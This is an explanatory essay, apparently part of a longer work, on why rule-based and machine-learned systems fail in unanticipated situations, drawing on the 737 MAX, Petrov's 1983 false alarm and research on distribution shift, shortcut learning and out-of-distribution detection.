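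Many other things went wrong, including maintenance and coordination between the two pilots. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, one of which was the reliance on a single sensor.

The repair was also a set of rules. MCAS now ignores the vanes if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, acts only once for each episode of high readings, and stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still raise the nose with the column alone. Two vanes can agree and still be wrong, for example if both have frozen in the same position. This last limit helps even when the measured angle is wrong.

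### 1983: has a missile been launched?

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes a computer there that analysed satellite data for signs of launches from American missile fields. The computer used light that looked like a launch as a proxy for an actual launch. It reported one missile and then four more.

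Petrov told TIME in 2015 that the satellites had reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty". He had still told his commanders that the alarm was false. After a six-month investigation, he and his colleagues learned that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds and the system had misclassified it as missile launches.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning. The main one was that it showed too few missiles, since he expected an American attack to be a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also doubted the satellite technology, and the ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), the protocols he had learned required him to report the attack anyway.

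The radar was another sensor, and engineers could have connected it to the rule. But the argument from the number of missiles depends on knowing the purpose of a first strike. Petrov showed understanding, in the practical sense used here, when he used his knowledge of what an attack is to predict what one would look like and saw that the alarm did not fit.

Petrov told TIME that he had put the chance of a real attack at 50-50 and had not wanted to be the person who started a third world war. At those odds, his decision depended more on weighing the consequences of each mistake than on recognising a false alarm better than the computer did. The evidence for his case is thinner than for the two air accidents, since much of it comes from his later recollections.

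Engineers could turn Petrov's reasoning into a rule, such as "treat fewer than 50 missiles as a false alarm until the radar confirms them". This rule would have worked that night, but it would fail if an enemy began with a few missiles aimed at the command centres. Petrov's expectation that a real attack would be large could have misled him in the same way, but he could weigh it alongside his other reasons for doubt.

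### Why designers can't list every exception

Two situations can produce the same readings but call for different actions. A rule that uses only those readings has to do the same thing in both, so it must get one of them wrong, however carefully programmers write it. For example, an aircraft's left shock absorber can be uncompressed and its wheels hardly turning both when it is still in the air and when it is sliding along a flooded runway.

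Designers can avoid this only by adding information that distinguishes the situations. Leyman points out that Airbus's A330 and A340 accept one main landing gear plus the nose gear as evidence of being on the ground, a test that the Warsaw aircraft would have passed several seconds earlier. But designers must anticipate the confusion before they can add the measurement that resolves it.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the general difficulty the qualification problem. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1979) traces it to his 1959 proposal for a program with common sense, which would store its knowledge as sentences in logic and deduce what to do. A sentence such as "a person can cross the river in the rowing boat" is true only with qualifications. The boat must have unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks. Anyone can add more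 conditions (the boat mustn't leak, it mustn't be chained to the bank), and no list of them, however long, guarantees that the sentence is true.

People don't check such a list before getting into a boat. They assume that nothing is wrong unless they notice a problem. McCarthy later formalized this as circumscription, in which a program assumes there are no obstacles except those it can infer from its stored facts. This spares the programmer from writing every exception into every rule. But the program still needs a way to represent an obstacle, and the A320's spoiler logic had no term for water on the runway.

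Even if designers could list every relevant condition, there could be too many combinations to test. If each condition is either true or false, *n* conditions have 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty conditions have 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about 12 days to test at one per second. At the same rate, 30 conditions would take 34 years and 40 would take nearly 35,000 years.

The task is usually easier than this count suggests, because most conditions don't affect most decisions. Testers can often find faults by checking every pair of conditions, and 20 conditions form only 190 pairs. But it took more than two conditions to cause the Warsaw overrun, which involved a fast approach, a tailwind, a landing on one side, a wet runway and worn tyres. There are 15,504 ways to choose five conditions from 20, and each group of five has 32 combinations of true and false. These counts also include only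 the conditions that somebody listed.

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby approached the problem from the side of the controller. His law of requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns a system that tries to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Suppose there are *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses, and that no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then the number of different outcomes is at least

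*D* / *R*

Ashby's principle that "only variety can destroy variety" means that a controller with 3 responses to 12 disturbances can at best reduce the number of possible outcomes to 4. To get the same outcome every time, it needs 12 responses, one for each disturbance, and it must be able to tell the disturbances apart to choose the right response.

The law follows from simple counting if each disturbance needs a different response. That assumption often fails in practice, which makes the designer's job easier. A lift can stop between floors in much the same way for a power cut, a broken door or an overheated motor, so its controller need not tell them apart. An aircraft touching down has no such single response, because its spoilers should stay shut until it is on the runway and then open.

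### Correct code and wrong requirements

Programmers usually work from requirements, which describe what the software must do. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents involving software nearly always come from flaws in the requirements rather than coding errors. The requirements either rest on wrong assumptions about how the equipment will behave or omit a state it can enter. Testing the code against the requirements will not reveal such a flaw, because the code does what the requirements specify.

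Her claim generalises from accidents that investigators have studied, and it does not mean that programmers rarely make mistakes. Testing is good at finding code that departs from its requirements, so the mistakes that go on to cause accidents will tend to be in the requirements.

The A320's spoiler logic and MCAS both fit her account well. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reports that a panel from ten regulatory bodies found that MCAS was not properly evaluated during certification. Better programming would not have fixed this, because the failure was in not examining an assumption.

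The Lion Air aircraft also had an ordinary software error, in which the software failed to meet a correct requirement. Boeing required every MAX to display a warning when its two vanes disagreed, but the display software Boeing received showed the warning only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20 per cent of airlines had bought one. Lion Air had not, so its pilots saw no warning. Boeing noticed the discrepancy in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. KNKT concluded that the missing warning left the crew without valid information about what was happening. The error alone did not cause the crash, but the warning might have exposed the bad reading.

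### When written rules work well

Written rules have the advantage that people can read them. After the MAX accidents, engineers could identify the exact condition that had triggered MCAS, change it, and work through what would happen if each part failed. People can also find problems in a rule by reading it closely. After the Warsaw accident, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin rewrote the pilots' manual's description of the A320 braking system as formal diagrams of states and actions, which helped him find ambiguities and gaps in the description.

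Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers, which is a stronger guarantee than any number of tests. But the proof doesn't establish that the specification suits the situations the program will meet. A proof that the A320 software released the spoilers only under the stated conditions would have held throughout the nine seconds at Warsaw.

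Inspection also takes a lot of time. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours over more than 22 months reviewing the MAX, and much of that work concerned one function in the flight-control software. The effort can be worthwhile. Communications of the ACM gives a rate of 1.4 crashes per million airline departures in 1989 and 0.2 fatal accidents per million in 2008. The two figures count slightly different things, and better automation was only part of the improvement, but they are not evidence that aviation's heavy use of written rules made flying more dangerous.

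Designers can also make a rule conservative, so that it errs towards the less harmful mistake. The A320's designers did this by keeping the spoilers locked whenever there was doubt. This guarded well against the spoilers opening in flight, but delayed their opening on the runway. Conservatism works best when one of the two mistakes does little harm, as when a lift stays still because a door has not quite closed.

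In a late draft, *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) distinguishes "bounded informatic situations" from the general common-sense one. In a bounded situation, someone has decided in advance which facts matter. A lift operates in something close to a bounded situation, as the comparison below shows.

| | A lift | An airliner landing in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| **What can enter the setting** | Walls keep other objects out of the shaft. | Wind and standing water can change within minutes. |
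| **How directly the system measures the state** | An electrical contact closes when the door does. | Load and wheel speed stand in for being on the ground. |
| **Whether one action is nearly always safe** | The lift can stop and stay where it is. | Acting too early and acting too late are both dangerous. |
| **Who keeps the assumptions true** | The owner maintains the doors and the shaft. | Manuals limit how crews fly, but nobody controls the weather. |

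A setting stays closed because people lock doors, replace worn parts and keep strangers away from the machinery. A railway can fence its track, and a factory can put a cage around a robot and cut the power when someone opens the gate, but a city can't close off a street that people need to use.

Even a lift can stop being a closed system. If a technician bridges a door contact with a wire during a repair and forgets to remove the wire, the circuit will signal that the door is closed even when it is open. The control software will then move the lift, as its rule requires.

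## Why do machine-learning systems fail on inputs unlike their training data?

Programmers who can't list every exception to a rule can train a model on examples instead. The designers of a driverless car, for instance, could supply thousands of pictures of police officers waving cars through red lights instead of defining what a wave looks like. But they still have to anticipate that situation to know to include those pictures in the training data.

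### What training optimises

Suppose engineers want a model that labels pictures. They start with *n* pictures, where picture *xᵢ* has the correct label *yᵢ*. A formula, the loss *L*, gives a large number when the model's answer *f*(*xᵢ*) is badly wrong and a small one when it is nearly right. Training makes the average loss as small as possible:

(1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Engineers then test the model on pictures they held back from training, usually chosen at random from the same collection. A good result shows that the model hasn't simply memorised its training pictures. A large test set also gives a reliable estimate of the model's average error on new pictures, provided they come from the same source in the same proportions.

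Because that estimate is an average, a model can fail completely on something rare with little effect on it. If one picture in 10,000 shows an officer directing traffic, getting every such picture wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to the model's error. The estimate also holds only while the pictures come from the same source. Two models can agree on every training and test picture but disagree on all others, and the procedure would not show engineers which one they had.

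### How the data can change

Researchers classify distribution shift by what changes between training and use.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then adapted for a new user. People mostly agree on what spam is, but each receives a different mix of messages.

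In label shift, a category becomes more or less common while its members look the same as before. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) compared chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays had the label "pneumonia", against 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). If a hypothetical model caught 90 per cent of pneumonia cases at both places and raised a false alarm for 10 per cent of the other patients, its alarms would be right 82 per cent of the time at Mount Sinai and 10 per cent of the time at NIH.

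In concept shift, the same input calls for a different label. The X-rays are also an example of this. The researchers' labelling software counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, but the labelling at the other two sites was stricter, so identical X-rays from different sites could have opposite labels. Tian (2024) calls this kind of change "posterior drift" in lecture slides.

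In practice, several kinds of change usually occur together. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's, and most were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so the images, the disease rate and the labels all differed.

### A limit on the error in use

Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse a model can get when it moves from a source domain, where engineers trained it, to a target domain, where people use it. The theorem covers models that sort inputs into two categories. Leaving aside a correction for limited samples, it is:

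*ε*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *ε*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*

Here *h* is the trained model, and *ε*ₛ(*h*) and *ε*ₜ(*h*) are its error rates in the source and target domains. The distance *d* is based on how often two rules that training could have produced disagree with each other in each domain. The largest difference between the source and target disagreement rates, over all pairs of such rules, is ½*d*. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one of these rules achieves.

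For example, suppose a model gets 2 per cent of source inputs wrong. The two rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between the domains disagree on 1 per cent of source inputs and 21 per cent of target inputs, a difference of 20 percentage points. The best single rule for both domains gets 1 per cent of source inputs and 2 per cent of target inputs wrong, which adds up to 3. The model's error rate on target inputs is then at most 2 + 20 + 3 = 25 per cent.

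The proof compares the model with that best single rule. In the target domain, the model can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½*d* higher than in the source domain, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The model's error rate in the target domain is therefore at most its error rate in the source domain, plus ½*d*, plus the best rule's error rates in both domains.

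A good test score shows only that *ε*ₛ(*h*), the model's error on the source domain, is low. Concept shift raises *λ*, the lowest combined error one rule can achieve on both domains, because no rule can satisfy two conflicting sets of labels. Engineers can't measure *λ* without labelled examples from the target domain. They can estimate *d*, the distance between the domains, without labels by training a second model to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the further apart the domains are. But this still requires a sample from the target domain, which engineers don't have for a situation nobody anticipated.

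Even with a sample, the bound can be too loose to use. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH's X-rays and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai's. That puts ½*d* close to its maximum of 1, so the theorem allows an error rate of 100 per cent. The real decline was much smaller. A pneumonia model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new patients there and 0.717 on NIH's. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The bound is so loose because it must hold even when the differences between the two sets of X-rays matter for finding pneumonia, and here most of them apparently did not matter much.

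### Shortcuts

The bound limits how large the error can be, but it doesn't explain how a model comes to rely on the wrong features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures to shortcuts, decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions.

In their simplest demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted the pictures by position, where people would have used shape. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its answers were no better than guesses.

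The collection contains an unintended regularity. Training favours whatever lowers the loss. Position lowers it as well as shape does and is easier for this network to extract, so the network learns to use position. Once the loss is low, little pushes the network to use shape too. The test pictures come from the same collection and have the same regularity, so the network passes. It fails only when used on pictures without that regularity.

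Some such regularities are real patterns in the world rather than accidents of data collection. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can label most cows correctly by detecting the grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. The network is using grass as a proxy for cows, much as the A320 used wheel load as a proxy for being on the ground. But an engineer chose the A320's proxy and wrote it down, so investigators could find it afterwards, whereas the network picked up its proxy in training, without anyone choosing it or recording it in a specification.

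The pneumonia model, which Zech and colleagues trained on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, is a more serious case. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same pool, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone, 0.733 on the NIH ones, and 0.815 at Indiana University's network of hospitals, which had supplied none of its training data. The pooled score was higher than the score for either hospital because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so a model could rank the pooled patients fairly well just by working out which hospital they came from. Ranking them by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861.

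The network could identify the hospital from many parts of an X-ray. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and these tokens differed between hospitals. The researchers also divided 100 of NIH's X-rays into 49 regions each and found that, on average, about 36 of the regions were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty.

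The researchers tested whether a model that could use the hospital in its predictions actually did so. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. The sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | Score on new X-rays from the same two hospitals | Score at Indiana |
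|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% at Mount Sinai, 9% at NIH | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did on data from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did elsewhere. Since the researchers changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that the model was using the hospital as a shortcut. The size of the decline is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and its scores have wide margins of error. Models trained on a single hospital did not do significantly worse at Indiana than at their own hospital.

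### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Shortcuts don't fully explain these failures, because training the same kind of network twice on the same data often produces different faults, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models with equally good test scores.

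For example, suppose a model adds up two measurements, *a* and *b*, with weights *u* and *v*, so its output is *ua* + *vb*. In all the training data, *a* and *b* happen to be equal, and the correct output is that shared value. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each. The weights the model ends up with depend on the random numbers training started from. Test data from the same source can't distinguish between these weights, because *a* and *b* are equal there too. But if an input has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the output is *u*, which the training data did not determine. Modern networks have millions of weights, so far more combinations can fit the same training data.

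D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers ± the standard deviation between copies. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual settings.

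| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but the scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on damaged ones, and a copy that did well on one kind of damage did not reliably do well on another. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet ones.

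The copies' accuracy varied less on ObjectNet than on damaged images, and most of these differences were modest compared with the overall fall in accuracy. All 50 copies did badly on heavily pixelated images. Underspecification therefore explains why engineers can't predict which version of a model they will get, but it explains less of the average version's poor performance.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the final training stage, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions' scores varied significantly more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Two versions gave equally reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities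 differed markedly on the new one. There were only 287 test photographs from the new camera, but the researchers checked that the small sample alone did not explain the larger spread.

This makes retraining risky for a carmaker. A new version of the perception software might match the old one on the company's test set but respond differently to a half-hidden cyclist in snow, and engineers would find out only if they tested for that case.

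### Familiar objects in unfamiliar views

Between 2018 and 2020, several research teams measured how much the performance of image models dropped when the objects were familiar and only the setting changed. The models are now old, so their scores are out of date, but the experimental designs are still worth knowing.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Google's Inception-v3 image classifier on detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects that a car might meet, such as a school bus and a traffic light. The classifier labelled 83 per cent of the rendered images correctly when they showed the objects from ordinary angles. When the researchers placed the objects at random positions and angles, it was right 3.09 per cent of the time for the median object. Turning an object by about 8 degrees could be enough to change a correct label to a wrong one.

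The 3 per cent figure exaggerates the practical problem. Random placement put some objects far from the camera, where they looked small, and most of the correct answers were for nearer objects. Most buses also stay upright, but a car is especially likely to meet a vehicle at an odd angle after a crash, when recognising it matters most. Cummings takes from this experiment the example of a motorcycle lying on the road, which software may fail to recognise.

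Two other classifiers trained on ImageNet also misclassified nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and a detector trained on a different image collection failed on about three quarters of them. Because these models have different designs but failed on many of the same inputs, a random seed can't be the main cause. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the training photographs are part of the cause, because people usually photograph a fire truck from a flattering angle and few photograph it upside down.

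Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, used real photographs instead of rendered ones. They randomised the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint so that a model could not use the usual links between an object and its surroundings. Object detectors did 40 to 45 per cent worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the dataset has its own biases, since it consists of indoor objects that many people own and can move. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, studied data shifts that occur in real-world use.

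The table of ResNet-50 and BiT scores gives some idea of how quickly the drop was already shrinking. ResNet-50 lost 50 percentage points between ImageNet and ObjectNet, and BiT lost 34. (ObjectNet shares only 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so these are not exact measures of the effect of the setting.)

Progress since then is harder to measure. The newer systems are mostly vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and can answer questions about an image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that models that score well on familiar kinds of data may do much worse on medical images, charts or unusual viewpoints. It notes that most benchmarks still use everyday photographs with short English captions, so they don't test for this.

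*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models, including CLIP and SigLIP2, on pictures chosen or altered to cause mistakes. One set, ImageNet-A, consists of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers consistently got wrong. CLIP models still lost significant accuracy on some of the pictures. *STATUS Bench* (2025) tested whether eight models could consistently identify an object's state. Most of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did no better than chance. Llama 3.2 Vision got 0.25 per cent on a strict score, where guessing would get 1.56 per cent. The researchers attribute the failures to a reliance on superficial cues, which sounds much like a shortcut.

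Neither study repeats the ObjectNet comparison, and *STATUS Bench* measures consistency under small changes rather than distribution shift. The studies are evidence that the weakness persisted in the models tested, several of which are older than today's best, but they don't show how much of the 2019 drop remains. Rerunning an old benchmark may not settle the matter, because its pictures have been public for years and may be in newer models' training data. *OODBench* (2026) is meant to stay current by automating the selection of unusual pictures, so that testers can add new sources with little manual work. Whether general-purpose models that reason about a scene do better is a separate question.

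### Why rare cases do not run out

Suppose a model handled every type of scene in its training data perfectly. It would still meet new types, and a simple method gives an estimate of how often. The Good-Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, says that the chance of the next observation being of an unseen type is about

*n*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of observations so far and *n*₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If engineers log a million traffic scenes and 1,200 types appear once each, then about 1,200 / 1,000,000, or 0.12 per cent, of new scenes will be of a type missing from the log.

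Each scene in the log can be compared with the other 999,999 to see whether its type appears among them. Only the 1,200 scenes that are the sole example of their type have no match, so 0.12 per cent of the logged scenes were new compared with all the rest. The next scene to arrive has nearly the same chance of being new. A fleet that passes through a million scenes a day would therefore meet about 1,200 of a type that its log had not covered.

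Longer logging lowers the rate, but possibly not by much. A one-off type stops being a one-off when it turns up again, but meanwhile other types appear for the first time. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of one-off types grows with the square root of the size of the log. After 100 times as much driving, there would be 12,000 one-offs in 100 million scenes, a rate of 0.012 per cent. Collecting 100 times the data would cut the rate only tenfold, and there would be ten times as many types with a single example. The square root is an assumption, not a measured fact about traffic. If scene types were few and evenly spread, the one-offs would soon vanish.

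The result also depends on how finely engineers divide scenes into types. If "person standing in a junction" is one type, the scene with the police officer doesn't count as new. The method also assumes that future scenes come from the same mixture as the logged ones, so it gives no estimate for a new city. A new scene isn't necessarily dangerous, as the pedestrian in a carnival costume showed.

A type of input that appears once in a million scenes is in some ways as troublesome as one that never appears, because it contributes only a millionth of the average loss and training does almost nothing to correct errors on it. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, lists a lack of training data for critical situations as one cause of poor performance. He recommends simulating situations that are too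 rare or too dangerous to collect on the road. He also expects that no safety argument will be complete at design time, so makers need to keep monitoring the cars in use.

### Does more data close the gap?

The comparison between ResNet-50 and BiT is good evidence that more examples help. BiT did better on every test, not just those with ordinary pictures. Its score doubled on ObjectNet and rose from 9 to 46 per cent on pictures with altered contrast. D'Amour and colleagues, who otherwise criticise standard practice, cite several studies from 2020 in which larger models trained on more data did better on a wide range of such tests. BiT is also a larger network than ResNet-50, so its scores don't show how much of the gain came from the extra data.

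The hospital study weakly supports the same view. At Indiana, the model trained on two hospitals scored 0.815, while the models trained on one scored 0.756 and 0.725. The pooled model could use a shortcut, but it still did at least as well as the others on outside patients. With 39 cases, the difference could be due to chance.

Other researchers think that each batch of new examples fixes one fault but not its underlying cause. Alcorn and colleagues tested this by retraining AlexNet, an older classifier that got 99.67 per cent of the random poses wrong, with images of the 30 objects in odd poses. Its error on new poses of those same objects fell to 6.7 per cent, but on seven new objects from the same categories it was still 89.2 per cent. Apparently, AlexNet had learned to recognise particular objects in odd poses, such as one fire truck seen from underneath, and this helped little with other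 objects of the same kind.

That is the clearest demonstration of a fix that covers only one case, but it is narrow. The network had a single example of each kind of vehicle, so it could not learn what upside-down fire trucks have in common. Alcorn and colleagues accept that training on many more objects might work, but they expect better results from models that explicitly represent three dimensions.

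Geirhos and colleagues claim more broadly that shortcut opportunities remain even when a dataset grows by several orders of magnitude. If cows stand on grass in most photographs, a billion photographs will contain the same pattern as a million. D'Amour and colleagues found that BiT was still underspecified. The performance of its copies varied more than that of ResNet-50's on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet, even though all the BiT copies started from the same pretrained model. Jia and colleagues found that "robust" versions of CLIP could be more vulnerable than the ordinary version to natural pictures that cause mistakes.

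These findings are easier to reconcile than the two camps' positions. In like-for-like experiments, more data reduced the average error but did not eliminate the failures. People who expect data to close the gap can fairly reply that 2020 was early and that the trend supported their view. But the Good-Turing estimate gives a reason to expect diminishing returns for rare situations, even if the trend continues for common ones.

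The variety of the examples probably matters more than their number. In the experiment with five equally sized sets of patients, the gap between home and outside scores almost vanished when both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, and the outside score was the highest of the five. Engineers can sometimes block a shortcut through the model's design instead of its training data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have sorted the stars and moons by position.

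Both remedies require somebody to know what the shortcut is. Zech and colleagues also found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so this was another possible shortcut. The researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand that the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer and that the hospital's archive stored their images with black and white reversed. Balancing the data by hospital would not have removed that difference.

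## Can a system tell when a situation is unfamiliar?

Engineers who can't find every shortcut in advance could still limit the harm by having the system flag unfamiliar inputs as they arrive, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The system could then abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person or a fallback. The easiest signal to try is the confidence score that most classifiers already attach to each label.

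### Why a classifier's confidence misleads

A classifier computes a score for every class it was trained on and converts the scores into percentages. If class *k* has the score *sₖ*, its confidence is

*e*^*sₖ* / Σ *e*^*sⱼ*

where the sum runs over all the classes. This formula is the softmax function, and its percentages add up to 100 whatever the input. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide 100 per cent between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an aeroplane. The nearest it can get to "neither" is an even split, and nothing in its training makes an even split the usual response to aeroplanes.

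A model can even become more confident as inputs get further from its training data. For example, a linear model might choose between "dog" and "cat" using a single measurement as the score for "dog" and always 0 as the score for "cat". A measurement of 1 gives "dog" a confidence of 73 per cent. A measurement of 10 gives it more than 99.99 per cent, even if no dog in the training data measured more than 2.

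Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network behaves in the same way. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the possible inputs divide into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores are linear. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into one region, where it stays. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and the confidence approaches 100 per cent. This happens for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical weights in that region.

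The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel can't be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied the pixel values in pictures of random noise until the network was 99.9 per cent confident, then cut the values back to the permitted range. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, was still more than 95 per cent confident about 99.9 per cent of the resulting pictures.

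As a remedy, they added noise pictures during training, altered each one to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised the network unless it spread its confidence evenly across the labels. The table gives the average confidence of two CIFAR-10 networks in their top label.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with altered noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar classes) | 94.9% | 94.8% |
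| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred other classes) | 76.4% | 76.4% |

With ten classes, 10 per cent is an even split, so the remedy worked perfectly on noise. It made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training pictures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding a suitable extra class stops confidence in the original classes from growing without limit, but the proof covers only inputs far from the training data. A car rarely meets random noise, and the things it gets wrong usually resemble something in its training data.

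### What else a detector can measure

A classifier's confidence score can help identify unfamiliar inputs even when the score itself is misleadingly high. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91 per cent. But a randomly chosen real digit received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A monitor can therefore flag inputs whose confidence falls below a set threshold.

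Using a model's confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that they draw lower confidence than familiar ones. This assumption becomes less reliable as the two grow more alike. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper text and then gave it blog posts. The model was more confident on the newspaper text than on the blog posts in only 61 per cent of comparisons.

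Another approach uses the network's features, the list of numbers to which it reduces a picture just before computing its scores. Engineers can record the average features of each class and flag any input whose features lie far from all of them. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in directions where the training examples vary little. This approach assumes that features learned for telling known classes apart will also separate those classes from new ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the distance measure scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5.

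A density model learns, without labels, how probable each possible picture is, and the monitor flags improbable ones. This method can fail badly. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes a density model trained on pictures of clothing that assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothes.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a highly probable input is not necessarily a normal one. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. Ordinary sequences nevertheless contain about 70 heads, because there are vastly more sequences of that kind, although each is less probable. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input's probability is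 typical rather than whether it is high. The method succeeded in many of the difficult cases, but its results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between density models.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that the models are simply wrong. Nobody would expect to find a house number in a collection of animal and vehicle pictures, however large, so a correct model of that collection would give it a probability of zero. Kirichenko and colleagues support this view with their finding that their models had learned how neighbouring pixels relate to each other rather than what the pictures showed.

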